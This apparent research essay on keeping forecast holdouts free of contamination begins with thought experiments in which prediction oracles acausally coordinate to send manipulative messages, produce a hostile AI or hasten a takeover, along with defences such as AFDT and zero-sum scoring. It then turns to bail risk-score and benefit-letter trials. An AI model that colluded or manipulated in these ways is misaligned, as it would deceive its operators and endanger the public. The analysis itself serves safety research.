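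If the opponent is an exact copy who sees the same situation and reasons in the same way, it will make the same choice, so the outcomes with 5 and 0 cannot happen. Both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, so a player who sees this cooperates. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. Oesterheld, who applies the idea to civilisations that could never meet, describes it as cooperating with a sufficiently similar opponent to make it more likely that the opponent cooperates too. The player's choice is evidence of the copy's choice but does not cause it.

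Causal decision theory rejects this reasoning. Under it, an agent should compare only what its actions cause, and so should defect even against a copy. Under functional decision theory, or FDT, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains the dispute with a game in which a player chooses between taking one or both of two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000, and a reliable predictor puts a million in the other only if it expects the player to take that box alone. Taking both boxes guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, and Schwarz considers it the rational choice. But almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, while most of those who take both leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares think decision theories should be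 judged by such results. The operators of a holdout need to know which way their oracle reasons, but they don't need to settle which theory is right.

If A and B both reason superrationally, each expects the other to reach the same conclusion, so they compare 0.8 with 0.95 and both send the manipulative message. This resembles acausal trade, which Armstrong defines in *Oracles* as a deal between two agents who cannot interact causally and may not even be sure that the other exists. He notes that playing against a copy in the next room differs from playing against one in the next universe, because players in adjoining rooms can interact after they have chosen. The oracles' situation is like the next-room case, because the AI they create can look up what each of them wrote and reward only those that kept their side. Armstrong therefore thought that his earlier method of preventing acausal trade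 would not work here.

### Building the oracle to reason causally

Armstrong says that two oracles that use only causal decision theory will not trade with each other. He doubts that this is enough, because operators can control only how their own oracle reasons. If they controlled every oracle, they would have simpler fixes. The realistic danger is an oracle that somebody else runs with weaker security or a different design.

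Suppose A reasons causally, B uses FDT, and each knows the other's code. B chooses the manipulative message whatever A does. A predicts this from B's code and manipulates too, because under the numbers above that gets it 0.95 on its erased questions, compared with 0.04 if it stays honest. B doesn't have to commit beforehand, as long as A can predict what B will do. Armstrong compares this to extortion but thinks it is closer to a trade, because both oracles end up better off. Giving A the same decision theory as B wouldn't prevent this, since both would then be willing to make the deal.

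A group of purely causal oracles, which Armstrong lists as safe, stays honest in this game only if its members start out expecting honesty from each other. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to a manipulative partner is to manipulate as well, so an oracle that merely expected the others to manipulate would join in.

### The anti-FDT agent

Armstrong's own remedy is a hybrid that he calls anti-FDT, or AFDT. The operators choose a harmless default answer, such as a blank page. The oracle then works in two steps:

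1. It supposes that it will give the default answer, and that every copy or simulation of it will do the same. From this it works out what everyone else would do.
2. It holds those predictions fixed and chooses its own best answer, as if that choice had no connection with them.

In the two-oracle game, A first works out what B would send if A's own page were blank. A blank page does not help B, so B has no reason to manipulate and sends the honest message. A's best reply to an honest message is also an honest message. The deal to help each other fails because A's first step assumes that A will not keep its side.

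Armstrong warns that if B always manipulates, or convincingly pretends that it always will, the AFDT oracle will manipulate too. To avoid this, the oracle would have to notice that B has no interest in manipulating a blank page, and that some earlier agent might have built B to be stubborn so that the oracle would manipulate. Armstrong also warns that AFDT models the world inaccurately, because it answers B's response to a blank page, while a clever B responds to what A will actually say. He regards this inaccuracy as a necessary drawback of refusing every trade.

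Armstrong also calls AFDT a bad decision theory in general. It takes both boxes in the game above and defects against its own copy. An AFDT agent would try to design a successor that did not use AFDT, so the operators would have to make sure that neither training nor the oracle itself removed it. He adds that in games where players gain by matching each other, an AFDT agent facing its own copy ends up with the default it started from. A poorly chosen default could lead two copies to the outcome the design was meant to prevent.

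AFDT also requires an oracle to know which oracle it is. An agent that does not know this may look for the policy that would be best for all its possible selves, which makes even causal reasoning resemble superrationality. Armstrong thought the operators could simply tell the oracle which box it was in. A commenter replied that a distant superintelligence could simulate the oracle and include the same instruction, so a trained model could not use the instruction to tell whether it was in a simulation. Armstrong suggested giving such simulations a prior probability of zero, but the commenter noted that the designers would have to build in that prior before the oracle existed.

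Another commenter objected to the first step. A can assume that it will give a blank page, but that doesn't mean B knows this, and B may keep acting on its own expectation of what A will say.

### One draw and the oracle's doubts

A shared random draw removes the two middle rows of the table. If the draw erases every answer or none, people never read one oracle's message while another is waiting for a score, so the oracles have nothing to trade. Armstrong warned that using a single oracle or a single global erasure event isn't enough if the oracle isn't sure of the arrangement. An oracle that suspects others exist can design an AI that will search for them and reward those that would have done the same for it.

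A commenter gave the example of an oracle that has to forecast tomorrow's weather and suspects there are others like it. It might write a message that manipulates people into rewarding all such oracles, hoping that others in its position do the same. The commenter worried that the problem could appear early, because it affects oracles that know less. Armstrong replied that the message works only if it produces the AI before the forecast comes due and the draw erases the other oracle's message. He thought the probability would not be very high at first and would depend on how many digits the oracle could write.

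The cooperating systems don't have to exist at the same time. Suppose an oracle forecasts a quantity two days ahead, and a hostile AI will take over in one day. That AI could reward the oracle for writing something that brought the takeover forward. An earlier oracle whose forecast period includes the new date could then bring the takeover forward again, and so on back in time. Armstrong's remedies include a shared erasure for all oracles whose answers appear within one forecast period, forecasts only a few minutes ahead, and a date that no oracle's forecast period may cross. Like a shared draw, each of these requires operators to cooperate.

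### Simulators without goals

A commenter under one of Armstrong's posts described the same failure in oracles that, unlike those discussed so far, don't choose their messages to earn rewards. One oracle predicts share prices and another predicts crop yields. Each simulates the world as it would be without that oracle and prints the result. Suppose the crop forecast contains the code of a hostile AI. In the share oracle's simulation, people read the crop forecast, the AI comes into being, and it moves share prices until they spell out its code. The share oracle then prints those prices. The crop oracle's simulation contains the share forecast, so the AI comes into being there too and makes crop yields spell out its code. Neither simulator has made a mistake, because each forecast is correct given the other.

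This is a fixed point like those that *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes for two firms' forecasts of semiconductor prices. The commenter's example does not show that two real simulators would reach it. Two harmless forecasts can also be consistent with each other, and the example gives no reason to expect the hostile pair instead. But neither causal reasoning nor a concern only for the current question would rule out the hostile pair, because the simulators are not choosing anything.

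The commenter proposed that each oracle search its simulated world for every process with the same logical structure as itself and delete that process's output. The comparison was to a simulation that changes the millionth digit of pi to 7 whenever anything computes it, so that even the mathematics books inside it print 7. Each of two such oracles would then predict a world in which the other's output is also missing. The commenter argued by induction that any number of these oracles would be safe together, although combining them with an ordinary simulator might still be dangerous.

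The proposal depends on a definition of "the same logical structure", which the commenter admitted would be hard to write down. Two runs of the same weights would presumably qualify. A rival developer's model might not, even if it had learned from many of the same outcomes. Another commenter objected that deleting an oracle's output does not mean that other systems know it is missing. Someone also raised this objection to AFDT.

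The same problem can arise with a single oracle, because people may respond to its absence by building another. Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle that predicts a world in which it does not exist. Someone asking it an important question is strong evidence that people want an oracle's answer, so in the world without it they would build a replacement and ask that instead. The replacement would also predict a world without itself, in which people build a third, and so on. The answers pass back along this chain until they reach a forecast that comes true when people read it, and the original oracle gives that forecast.

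They suggest replacing the oracle with a much simpler predictor that has fixed probabilities, so that people in the imagined world have something to consult and the chain stops. The operators would have to choose that predictor themselves, since an oracle that could choose it could also exploit the choice. A reader suggested imagining instead that oracles exist but that nobody can ever read their predictions, as if by a law of nature. That world would be closer to the real one than a world in which oracles are impossible. A weaker version, in which only one oracle stays silent, fails because, as another reader pointed out, people would just build one that works.

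### Scoring predictors against each other

In a later paper, *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) tries, without hiding any forecasts, to remove the incentive to influence events. A decision maker asks for a forecast of what will happen under each available action and then picks an action. The forecast can't affect the outcome after that, but a single predictor could lie beforehand to steer the choice.

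Suppose a manager picks whichever of two projects is forecast as more likely to succeed. Project 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 and project 2 with probability 0.25. The predictor's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If both forecasts are accurate, the manager picks project 1 and the expected score is −0.69. If the predictor instead gives project 1 a probability of only 0.2, the manager picks project 2, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56. The false forecast is never tested, because the manager doesn't try project 1.

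Hudson proposes using at least two predictors and giving each one its own score minus the average score of the others. The manager believes the more optimistic forecast for each project. If predictor A lies about project 1 while predictor B is honest, the manager still picks project 1, and A scores 0.22 less than B. If both lie, the manager picks project 2 and both score zero, but either predictor could gain 0.22 by telling the truth. Making the outcome easier to predict no longer benefits a predictor, because it raises both predictors' original scores equally. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth, and the predictors report that action's prospects honestly. He also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules achieve this, so developers are unlikely to get the property by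 accident.

In a toy experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained models with a gradient that included their influence on the choice of action. Models trained in the ordinary way became more accurate about the actions chosen but less accurate overall, and the decision maker's gains levelled off. Models trained with the zero-sum score kept improving on both counts. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation from a model that had already learned it.

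The theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. In *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson describes a predictor that knows nothing and rates all outcomes equally likely. Its score is the same whatever happens, so subtracting it from a rival's score does not reduce the rival's incentive to steer the outcome. In his project report on Manifund, a research funding site, Hudson writes that he could not extend the result to predictors with private information and now thinks doing so is unlikely without unrealistic assumptions.

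Using copies of one model would solve the problem of unequal knowledge, but only if each copy reasons causally. Hudson calls ensuring this an open problem. A superrational copy predicts that the other copy will give the same forecast it does. The difference between their scores is then always zero, whether they lie or tell the truth, so the score gives neither copy a reason to be honest.

The method also covers only influence that passes through the decision maker's choice among the listed actions. When there is no list and one forecast is published, Hudson shows that zero-sum predictors settle on a forecast that comes true after publication. If several forecasts would come true, the predictors have no incentive to choose one over another. For the retailer's shares, they would have no reason to prefer 30 percent to 95, whereas a holdout with clean labels favours 30.

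### What the oracles must be able to do

Armstrong said that whether superrational oracles would cooperate against people depends on their decision theories, their incentives and the operators' precautions. His argument is a thought experiment, and it requires an oracle that chooses answers by comparing the rewards it expects. The oracle must also suspect that others exist and treat their choices as linked to its own, or be able to predict an oracle that does. It must also know a message that would lead people to build a powerful AI before the forecast comes due. The network with 128 hidden units in Armstrong and O'Rorke's simulation meets none of these conditions.

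It would be hard to tell from training whether a more capable system meets these conditions. Rubi and Johannes hope that training will produce causal reasoners by default, because in the training data the answer has no effect on the outcome. But a clever oracle that reasons superrationally would behave identically on those examples and differ only where cooperation benefits it. They add that such an oracle could also defeat attempts to make it care only about the current question, since it might accept a worse score now, expecting its past and future copies to do the same.

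A system without goals of its own can still reproduce the plans of a system that has goals. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a purely predictive model makes each output its best prediction and does not shape early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. If such a model predicts that a hostile AI is the author of a text, it will write what that AI would write, possibly without its users realising.

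Even if no oracle can do any of this, the operators still face the ordinary contamination described in the company example. Using the same random draw for every system prevents that contamination, whatever the oracles may suspect about each other.

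## A judge who sees risk scores for some defendants and not for others

A shared random draw stops copies of a model from releasing a forecast that the operators meant to withhold, but readers may still apply what they learned from earlier forecasts to withheld questions. A judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, was in this position during a randomized trial between 2017 and 2019.

### The trial

The forecasts came from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a formula that scores how likely an arrested person is to miss court or commit a new crime if released before trial. Its nine factors cover age and criminal history, but not race or gender. Scientists funded by Arnold Ventures, formerly the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, built it from past cases, according to the Access to Justice Lab's *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report*.

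In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a court employee numbered the cases as they arrived, and staff calculated risk scores for every case. If the number was even, they gave the judge a printout. It showed scores from 1 to 6 for the risks of missing court and of a new crime, a yes-or-no flag for violent crime, and the age and criminal history behind these scores. It also recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires a promise to return to court but no payment. The judge was free to ignore the recommendation. If the number was odd, the judge got no printout. In both arms the judge had a police affidavit and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job, family or record.

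The odd-numbered cases are a holdout in the sense used here, because staff had the scores on file but the judge did not see them. The researchers describe a single judge, but the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* describes multiple court commissioners reading the scores.

The first results cover 1,891 cases from the first year. These are the percentages in each arm, worked out from the published counts.

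| | Judge saw the scores (948 cases) | Scores withheld (943 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.4% | 74.8% |
| Decision matched the PSA's recommendation | 75.5% | 69.9% |
| Defendant missed court | 29.7% | 29.3% |
| New criminal activity | 27.3% | 28.0% |
| New violent criminal activity | 6.3% | 5.2% |

Imai and colleagues conclude that the printouts had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. But the judge did read them. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) compared decisions with recommendations from the same trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* and found that the two matched 5.6 percentage points more often when the judge had the printout (standard error 2.0). The number of signature bonds hardly changed because the judge became harsher with some defendants and more lenient with others. The judge's rate of wrong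 decisions did not change.

Similar arms do not prove that the withheld cases were uncontaminated. The 5.6-point gap shows that the judge treated the two arms differently, but some of what the judge learned may still have carried over to the withheld cases.

### How it could carry over

The printout lists the scores beside the facts that produced them, so a judge can learn the formula from examples. After a few months, the judge may expect a young defendant with two missed court dates to score a 5. When a prosecutor describes such a record in an odd-numbered case, the judge can guess the missing score.

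The judge may also dislike treating similar people differently because of a digit in a case number. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that this wish for consistency could lead the judge toward using scores in every case or in none. The judge might infer the missing scores, which would contaminate the odd-numbered cases, or ignore the printed ones, which would make the even-numbered cases resemble unassisted ones.

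Imai and colleagues assumed that no case affected another, which they considered reasonable because they analysed only the first hearing of each arrested person. This keeps a defendant's earlier case from influencing a later one, but cases could still affect one another through the judge, who heard all of them.

Imai and colleagues tested whether the scores affected later decisions through the judge. The cases fell on 274 hearing dates, about seven a day. If the scores carried over, decisions on one date might depend on the share of cases with scores on the date before. They measured this dependence, then measured it again many times after replacing the real assignments on the earlier dates with simulated coin flips. The real value was typical of the simulated ones (p = 0.71). In further simulations, the test had an 80 percent chance of detecting a carry-over when the odds of a harsher decision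 were about 2.7 times as high after a day when every case had scores as after a day when none did. They therefore advise caution in interpreting the test.

Raji and Liu argue that the test could not detect the interference that concerns them. They describe a judge who responds to the overall share of cases that come with scores, which is close to one half after a few hundred cases and stays there when the cases are reshuffled. The test would also miss the effect of a judge learning the formula, because a judge who has worked it out by the third month will use it on every later date, whether there were two printouts or six the day before.

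### Raji and Liu's judges

In Raji and Liu's model, a judge has a default decision for every case. When the printed recommendation differs from that default, the judge follows the recommendation with a certain probability, called responsiveness. Earlier researchers usually treated responsiveness as a fixed trait of the judge. Raji and Liu let it depend on what the judge has already seen, so the decision on case 50 depends on which of the first 49 cases came with scores. They prove that this violates the no-interference assumption.

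They then compare two ways of running a trial with two identical judges. In one, each judge sees scores for half of their cases. In the other, one judge sees scores for every case and the other sees none. Before adopting the scores, a court would want to know the effect of providing them for every case. Under these models, randomizing by judge estimates that effect correctly. The table shows the error from randomizing by case.

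| Model | How the judge changes | Error when randomizing by case |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment exposure | Follows recommendations more often when more cases come with scores | Too low by $a\rho/2$ |
| Capacity constraint | Follows them less often after reading many high-risk scores | Too high by $a\rho\gamma/2$ |
| Low trust | Follows them less often after seeing many wrong scores | Too high by $a\rho\theta/2$ |

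Here $a$ is how strongly the judge reacts, $\rho$ is the average gap between the recommended decision and the default one, $\gamma$ is the share of scores that are high-risk, and $\theta$ is the share that turn out wrong. The direction of the error depends on the judge's psychology, which the trial does not show.

The Dane County figures give an idea of the size of the effect, though Raji and Liu do not make this calculation. The judge departed from the recommendation in 30.1 percent of cases without a printout and 24.5 percent with one. The printout therefore led the judge to follow the recommendation in about 19 percent of the cases where they would otherwise have departed from it. In the treatment-exposure model, this responsiveness is $b + a/2$ for a judge who sees half the scores and $b + a$ for one who sees them all, where $b$ is the part that does not depend on exposure. If the whole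 19 percent is $b$, giving scores in every case would raise agreement by 5.6 percentage points. If $b$ is close to zero, the increase would be about 11 points.

Raji and Liu also reassigned the real cases to simulated judges who follow these models. Dividing the scores differently between the judges changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but barely changed it for white men. The simulated judges were built to follow the models' assumptions, and the data included only 154 non-white women, so these results illustrate the models and are not evidence about the real judge.

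In all three models, the judge returns to the default decision whenever there is no printout. The odd-numbered cases, which have no printout, therefore turn out exactly as they would have if the scores had never existed, and their outcomes would make clean training labels. Interference affects only the even-numbered cases. Raji and Liu mention a judge who guesses at missing scores, but their formulas leave out that possibility, which is the one that matters for a holdout.

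### Unassisted decisions after long assistance

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define the missing effect. Their skilling effect compares two people who both decide a case without help. One had the algorithm's advice on every earlier case, and the other never had it:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[Y_{it}(\text{advice until } t-1,\ \text{none at } t) - Y_{it}(\text{never any advice})\big].$$

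In a forecast holdout, this effect contaminates a withheld question when the operators have released every earlier forecast, because the reader's experience with those forecasts still influences the outcome. Wang and Baiocchi are mainly interested in whether people decide worse once the advice stops, which means they have lost skill, or better, which means they have gained some. Either change makes the outcome a flawed training label.

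There is little good evidence about the size of this effect. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance, 149 of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with repeated exposure. They cite a multicentre observational study of whether doctors who perform colonoscopies lose skill after working with AI, but they say evidence for such losses is only beginning to emerge. That study did not assign exposure at random, so other changes in the clinics could explain its result.

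Their formulas for the bias of a trial that flips a coin for each case assume a skilling effect of zero. Suppose readers come to agree with the tool more as they use it. In a long trial, the estimated benefit of full assistance is then too low by

$$(1-p)(2\mu-1)\beta,$$

where $p$ is the share of cases with assistance, $\mu$ is the tool's accuracy, and $\beta$ is how much constant use raises the chance of agreeing with it. With $\mu = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the error is 6 points when half the cases have assistance and 0.6 points when 95 percent do. Operators who withhold only 5 percent of forecasts can therefore estimate the effect of release quite well. But their readers have also had the most practice at guessing what a withheld forecast would have been.

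### The dilution formula

Let $c$ be the share of withheld cases that readers handle as if they had seen the forecast, and let $\Delta$ be the true effect of releasing it. If clean outcomes average $\mu_0$, released cases average $\mu_0 + \Delta$ and withheld cases average $\mu_0 + c\Delta$. The measured difference is

$$(\mu_0 + \Delta) - (\mu_0 + c\Delta) = (1-c)\,\Delta.$$

A reader who moves halfway towards the forecast in every case has the same effect on this average as one who fully adopts it in half the cases.

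The number of cases needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so contamination multiplies the required sample by $1/(1-c)^2$. That means 1.56 times as many cases at $c = 0.2$ and four times as many at $c = 0.5$. If one in five odd-numbered cases in Dane County had been contaminated in this way, the measured rise of 5.6 points in agreement would correspond to a true rise of 7. At the usual 5 percent significance and 80 percent power, a trial needs about 640 cases per arm to detect 7 points and about 990 to detect 5.6.

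### Why training labels suffer more

Researchers can recruit more cases to recover the power lost in a comparison of two arms, but more cases do not correct biased labels. Suppose that 30 percent of defendants would miss court if the judge had never seen a score, that 20 percent would do so if the judge always used scores, and that $c$ is 0.2. The withheld cases then miss court 28 percent of the time, 2 points below the rate without scores. Increasing the number of withheld cases from 500 to 50,000 reduces the sampling error from about 2 points to 0.2, but the average stays near 28 percent. A predictor trained on these labels will therefore still underestimate the risk without scores by about 2 points.

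The comparison arm is also what would allow a correction. Researchers who know from some other source that $c$ is 0.2 can divide the measured difference of 8 points by 0.8 to get 10, then add this to the released average of 20 to recover the clean rate of 30 percent. Operators who train only on withheld cases have thrown away the released average. They could bring it back with

$$\mu_0 = \frac{\text{withheld average} - c \times \text{released average}}{1-c},$$

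which gives (28 − 4)/0.8 = 30. But this puts the outcomes of released forecasts back into training. If the operators believe that $c$ is 0.1, they get 28.9, and the figure moves whenever the predictor moves the released outcomes. The reward for influence returns in a weaker form. The correction also applies only to averages and cannot recover the clean outcome for a particular defendant.

*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses outcomes from the Dane County trial as training data for a new recommendation rule. Learning from such data is difficult even without interference, because when a judge imposes cash bail, nobody observes what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this the selective labels problem. If the judge has absorbed the scores shown in other cases, those scores also influence which outcomes are observed in the withheld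 cases.

### Randomizing by reader

The most direct remedy is to give some readers every forecast and others none, as Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggested for doctors. If cases go to readers at random, those decided by readers who saw no forecasts provide clean labels.

Randomizing by judge requires many judges, because judges differ in severity and 100 cases from one judge are less informative than one case from each of 100 judges. The standard multiplier for the sample size is $1 + (m-1)r$, where $m$ is the number of cases per judge and $r$ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between judges. With 100 cases per judge and $r = 0.05$, the trial needs 5.95 times as many cases, compared with 1.56 times for a trial that randomizes by case with contamination $c = 0.2$. Randomizing by case needs fewer cases to detect an effect until $c$ passes 0.59. For collecting labels,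 randomizing by judge is better, because a larger sample makes up for differences between judges but doesn't reduce contamination.

Dane County could not have done this with a single judge. Unexposed readers also run out once a tool becomes routine. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that from 3 January 2020 the county would print scores for all eligible defendants in custody.

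### Randomizing by period

Researchers can also switch the forecasts on or off for the same reader at a random date. Wang and Baiocchi propose a design in which some people always have the tool, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at random dates. Comparing people who have just stopped with people who never had the tool gives an estimate of the skilling effect, which randomizing each case separately cannot provide without further assumptions.

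A trial with five periods has ten possible schedules, so it needs at least ten decision-makers, and in practice many more. In simulations where readers grew to trust the tool, Wang and Baiocchi's design estimated the overall effect more accurately than case-level randomization only with more than about 3,700 decision-makers when past exposure had a weak influence ($\beta = 0.05$), or more than about 175 when it had a strong one ($\beta = 0.2$).

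Outcomes from before a judge first sees risk scores make better training labels than outcomes from after the judge stops seeing them. The judge will still remember earlier scores, and the operators do not know how long the scores' influence lasts. If the operators alternate weeks with and without scores, only the weeks before the first release are certain to be free of that influence. Labels from those weeks become outdated as defendants and court practice change.

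### Separating readers from deciders

Operators can also keep people who read released forecasts from deciding withheld questions. Dane County did this in part, because the staff who calculated the scores did not set bail. Full separation would have sent every odd-numbered case to a judge who had never seen a printout. Similarly, an investment fund could have one trading desk read forecasts and trade the shares they cover, while a second desk trades the remaining shares without forecasts. This works only if the operators control who decides what, and it fails if the first desk's trades move prices that the second desk watches.

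Readers can also affect one another. Wang and Baiocchi note that doctors can change each other's opinion of a tool, and that a tool which sends more of one doctor's patients to intensive care leaves fewer beds for another's. They suggest assigning whole sites to the same schedule when this happens. To measure how much one person's treatment affects others, researchers use two-stage randomization, in which the share of people treated varies at random from group to group.

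## Benefit letters that changed what unaddressed coworkers did

Duflo and Saez (2003), in *The Role of Information and Social Interactions in Retirement Plan Decisions*, measured how an invitation affects people who never received it. They used a large American university's yearly benefits fair in November 2000, where staff could ask about health insurance and retirement plans. The study covered about 6,200 non-faculty staff who were eligible for the university's voluntary retirement savings plan but had not joined it. A week before the fair, Duflo and Saez wrote to some of these employees and promised them $20 if they came. The others could attend without the reward.

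### Two random draws

The researchers sorted the university's 330 departments into groups of three with similar size and savings plan participation, then picked two from each group at random. In those 220 departments, each employee outside the plan had a 50% chance of getting a letter. As a result, 2,039 employees got a letter, 2,129 in the same departments did not, and 2,043 were in departments where nobody got one.

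| | Got a letter | No letter, but colleagues got one | No letters in the department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attended the fair | 28.0% | 15.1% | 4.9% |
| In the savings plan after 4.5 months | 4.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| In the savings plan after 11 months | 8.9% | 8.8% | 7.5% |

Employees who got no letter but whose colleagues did were three times as likely to attend as staff in departments without letters, although they could not claim the $20. Duflo and Saez saw employees arriving in groups, and suggest that recipients invited colleagues or reminded them of the event.

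The attendance figures for people without letters are partly estimates, because the benefits office did not let Duflo and Saez record those people's names. Instead, the researchers counted everyone at the door and ran a raffle whose entrants had to give their department. Of the 1,044 visitors without letters, 766 entered, and the researchers scaled up from these. If all the others had come from departments where nobody got a letter, the attendance rate for people without letters would be 11 percent in departments where some coworkers got one and 9 percent in the rest, instead of 15.1 and 4.9.

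The enrolment data avoid this problem because they come from the university's own records, but the effects are small. After adjusting for age, salary and similar characteristics, Duflo and Saez estimate the effect on unaddressed colleagues' enrolment at 1.25 percentage points after 4.5 months (standard error 0.54) and 1.23 points after 11 months (standard error 0.86). Only the earlier estimate is statistically significant.

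Duflo and Saez offer three explanations for why letter recipients joined the plan no more often than their unaddressed colleagues, but their experiment cannot separate them. Employees who visited the fair may have passed on what they learned to the rest of their department. People who came for $20 may have been less interested in retirement saving than people who came with a colleague. The payment itself may have led recipients to take the fair less seriously. Which explanation is right matters little for a holdout, because in each case the letters changed what unaddressed employees did.

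### What one draw would have found

By comparing departments, Duflo and Saez estimate that the letters brought in about 50 extra savers, who together put aside some $175,000 a year. If they had instead randomized individual employees across the whole university, nearly every department would have contained some letter recipients, and they could only have compared the first two columns of the table. After 11 months, 8.9 percent of recipients and 8.8 percent of coworkers who got no letter had joined the plan. The researchers would have concluded that the letters did nothing for enrolment and that the $12,000 they paid in rewards had been wasted.

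The same mistake affects estimates of how much the fair itself helped. What Duflo and Saez call a naive estimate compares employees with and without letters as if each letter affected only its recipient. By this estimate, attending the fair raises the chance of being in the plan after 11 months by 3.2 percentage points. Comparing only unaddressed employees, in departments with and without letters, gives 13.1 points, which they regard as an upper limit because it may include the influence of colleagues who went. The standard errors are large, at 4.0 and 8.3 points respectively.

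Randomizing whole departments, so that either everyone or no one in a department got a letter, would have avoided the error. This design would have measured the combined effect of the letters correctly, but it could not have shown how much of that effect passed from one colleague to another.

The unaddressed employees in the coin-flip trial correspond to the withheld questions in an ordinary forecast holdout. A predictor trained on them would estimate that about 15 percent of staff go to the fair unprompted, when the true figure is about 5 percent.

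### Four effects

Hudgens and Halloran developed the general theory of this kind of design in *Toward Causal Inference With Interference* (2008). They wrote about infectious disease, where one person's vaccination can protect another. In a two-stage trial, researchers randomly assign each group to a treatment programme, such as "vaccinate half" or "vaccinate nobody", and then randomly choose which members of the group to treat. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (2025), a review, credits Hudgens and Halloran and a few others with starting the serious study of interference.

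Let $s$ be the share of a group that gets the treatment. In groups with share $s$, $\bar Y(1; s)$ is the average outcome of treated people, $\bar Y(0; s)$ is the average outcome of untreated people, and $\bar Y(s)$ is the average over everyone. The four comparisons below are signed so that a positive number means the treatment raised the outcome.

$$\text{Direct} = \bar Y(1; s) - \bar Y(0; s)$$

$$\text{Indirect} = \bar Y(0; s) - \bar Y(0; 0)$$

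$$\text{Total} = \bar Y(1; s) - \bar Y(0; 0)$$

$$\text{Overall} = \bar Y(s) - \bar Y(0)$$

The direct effect is what a person gains from their own treatment when a share $s$ of the group is treated. The indirect effect is what an untreated person gains because others in the group were treated. The total effect is the sum of the two. The overall effect is the change in the whole group's average outcome, and equals the indirect effect plus $s$ times the direct effect.

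For the benefit letters $s$ is one half, and the effects in percentage points are as follows.

| Effect | Fair attendance | In the plan after 4.5 months | In the plan after 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.9 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Indirect | 10.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Total | 23.1 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Overall | 16.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

A one-draw trial would have estimated only the direct effect, which was just over half of the total effect on attendance and almost none of the total effect on enrolment after 11 months.

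The dilution formula used for the Dane County judge assumes that a share $c$ of withheld cases turn out as if the forecast had been released. A two-stage trial can estimate $c$ by dividing the indirect effect by the total effect. This gives 0.44 for attendance and 0.93 for enrolment after 11 months. For enrolment after 4.5 months it gives 2.6, which is impossible for a share. That estimate is noisy, but the formula also assumes that an untreated person never responds more strongly than a treated one, which may not hold if paid visitors take the fair less seriously than unpaid ones.

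These definitions describe a group by the share of its members who are treated, regardless of which members they are. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, a trial in Honduran villages, makes this assumption explicit and calls it stratified interference. The assumption may not hold for forecasts, since one released forecast about a dominant supplier could affect a retailer more than twenty about small competitors. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* notes that estimates of these effects can also be biased when groups differ in size, and cites a version by Basse and Feller that weights them by sample size. The university's departments did differ in size, with a mean of 30 staff and a median of about 15.

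### Silent groups of questions

An operator can apply the two draws to forecasts. Questions about clothing retailers, their suppliers and their lenders might form one group, and questions about shipping another. The first draw picks the silent groups, in which the operator records a forecast on every question but releases none. In the remaining, open groups, the second draw picks which forecasts to withhold, and the operator releases the rest. Withheld questions in the open groups are exposed to related releases, unlike those in the silent groups. The difference in average outcomes between these two sets of questions is the indirect effect, and it estimates the average contamination in the open groups.

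Suppose share prices drop for 30 percent of retailers in the silent groups and 38 percent of withheld retailers in the open groups. Releasing forecasts on related questions has then raised the rate among withheld retailers by about 8 points. All the withheld questions in an ordinary holdout are of the open kind, so its operators would mistake 38 percent for the uncontaminated rate.

Operators who have silent groups can train only on labels from those groups and use the withheld questions in open groups only to measure contamination. Readers interested in a silent group's subject, however, get no forecasts on it. An operator who puts 5 percent of questions into silent groups and withholds 5 percent of the rest withholds 9.75 percent in all. If the measured contamination is negligible, the operator can go back to withholding single questions.

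Measuring an indirect effect like this takes many groups. Duflo and Saez compared 4,879 employees in 330 departments after 11 months, and their estimate of the indirect effect had a standard error of 0.86 percentage points. A trial with that precision has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of about 2.4 points, almost a third of the 7.5 percent who joined without any letters, and could easily miss smaller contamination. The release rate in the open groups also has to match the one the operators normally use, because contamination depends on it.

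Withholding forecasts by group also makes it harder to infer a hidden forecast from the answers to related questions, because those questions are in the same withheld group. Operators only have to identify a question's group, which is easier than recognising two wordings of the same question. Every copy of the model still has to use the same random assignment of groups.

### Groups that leak

The calculation requires that releases in one group do not affect another. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* calls this partial interference, meaning that people may affect others within their group but not outside it. Without it, $\bar Y(0; 0)$ is no longer free of contamination. Suppose released forecasts raise the chance of a fall on withheld questions by 10 percentage points in open groups and 4 in silent groups. The comparison then shows 6 points of contamination, and a predictor trained on the silent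 groups is still off by 4 points. If the leak affects both kinds of group equally, the comparison shows no contamination.

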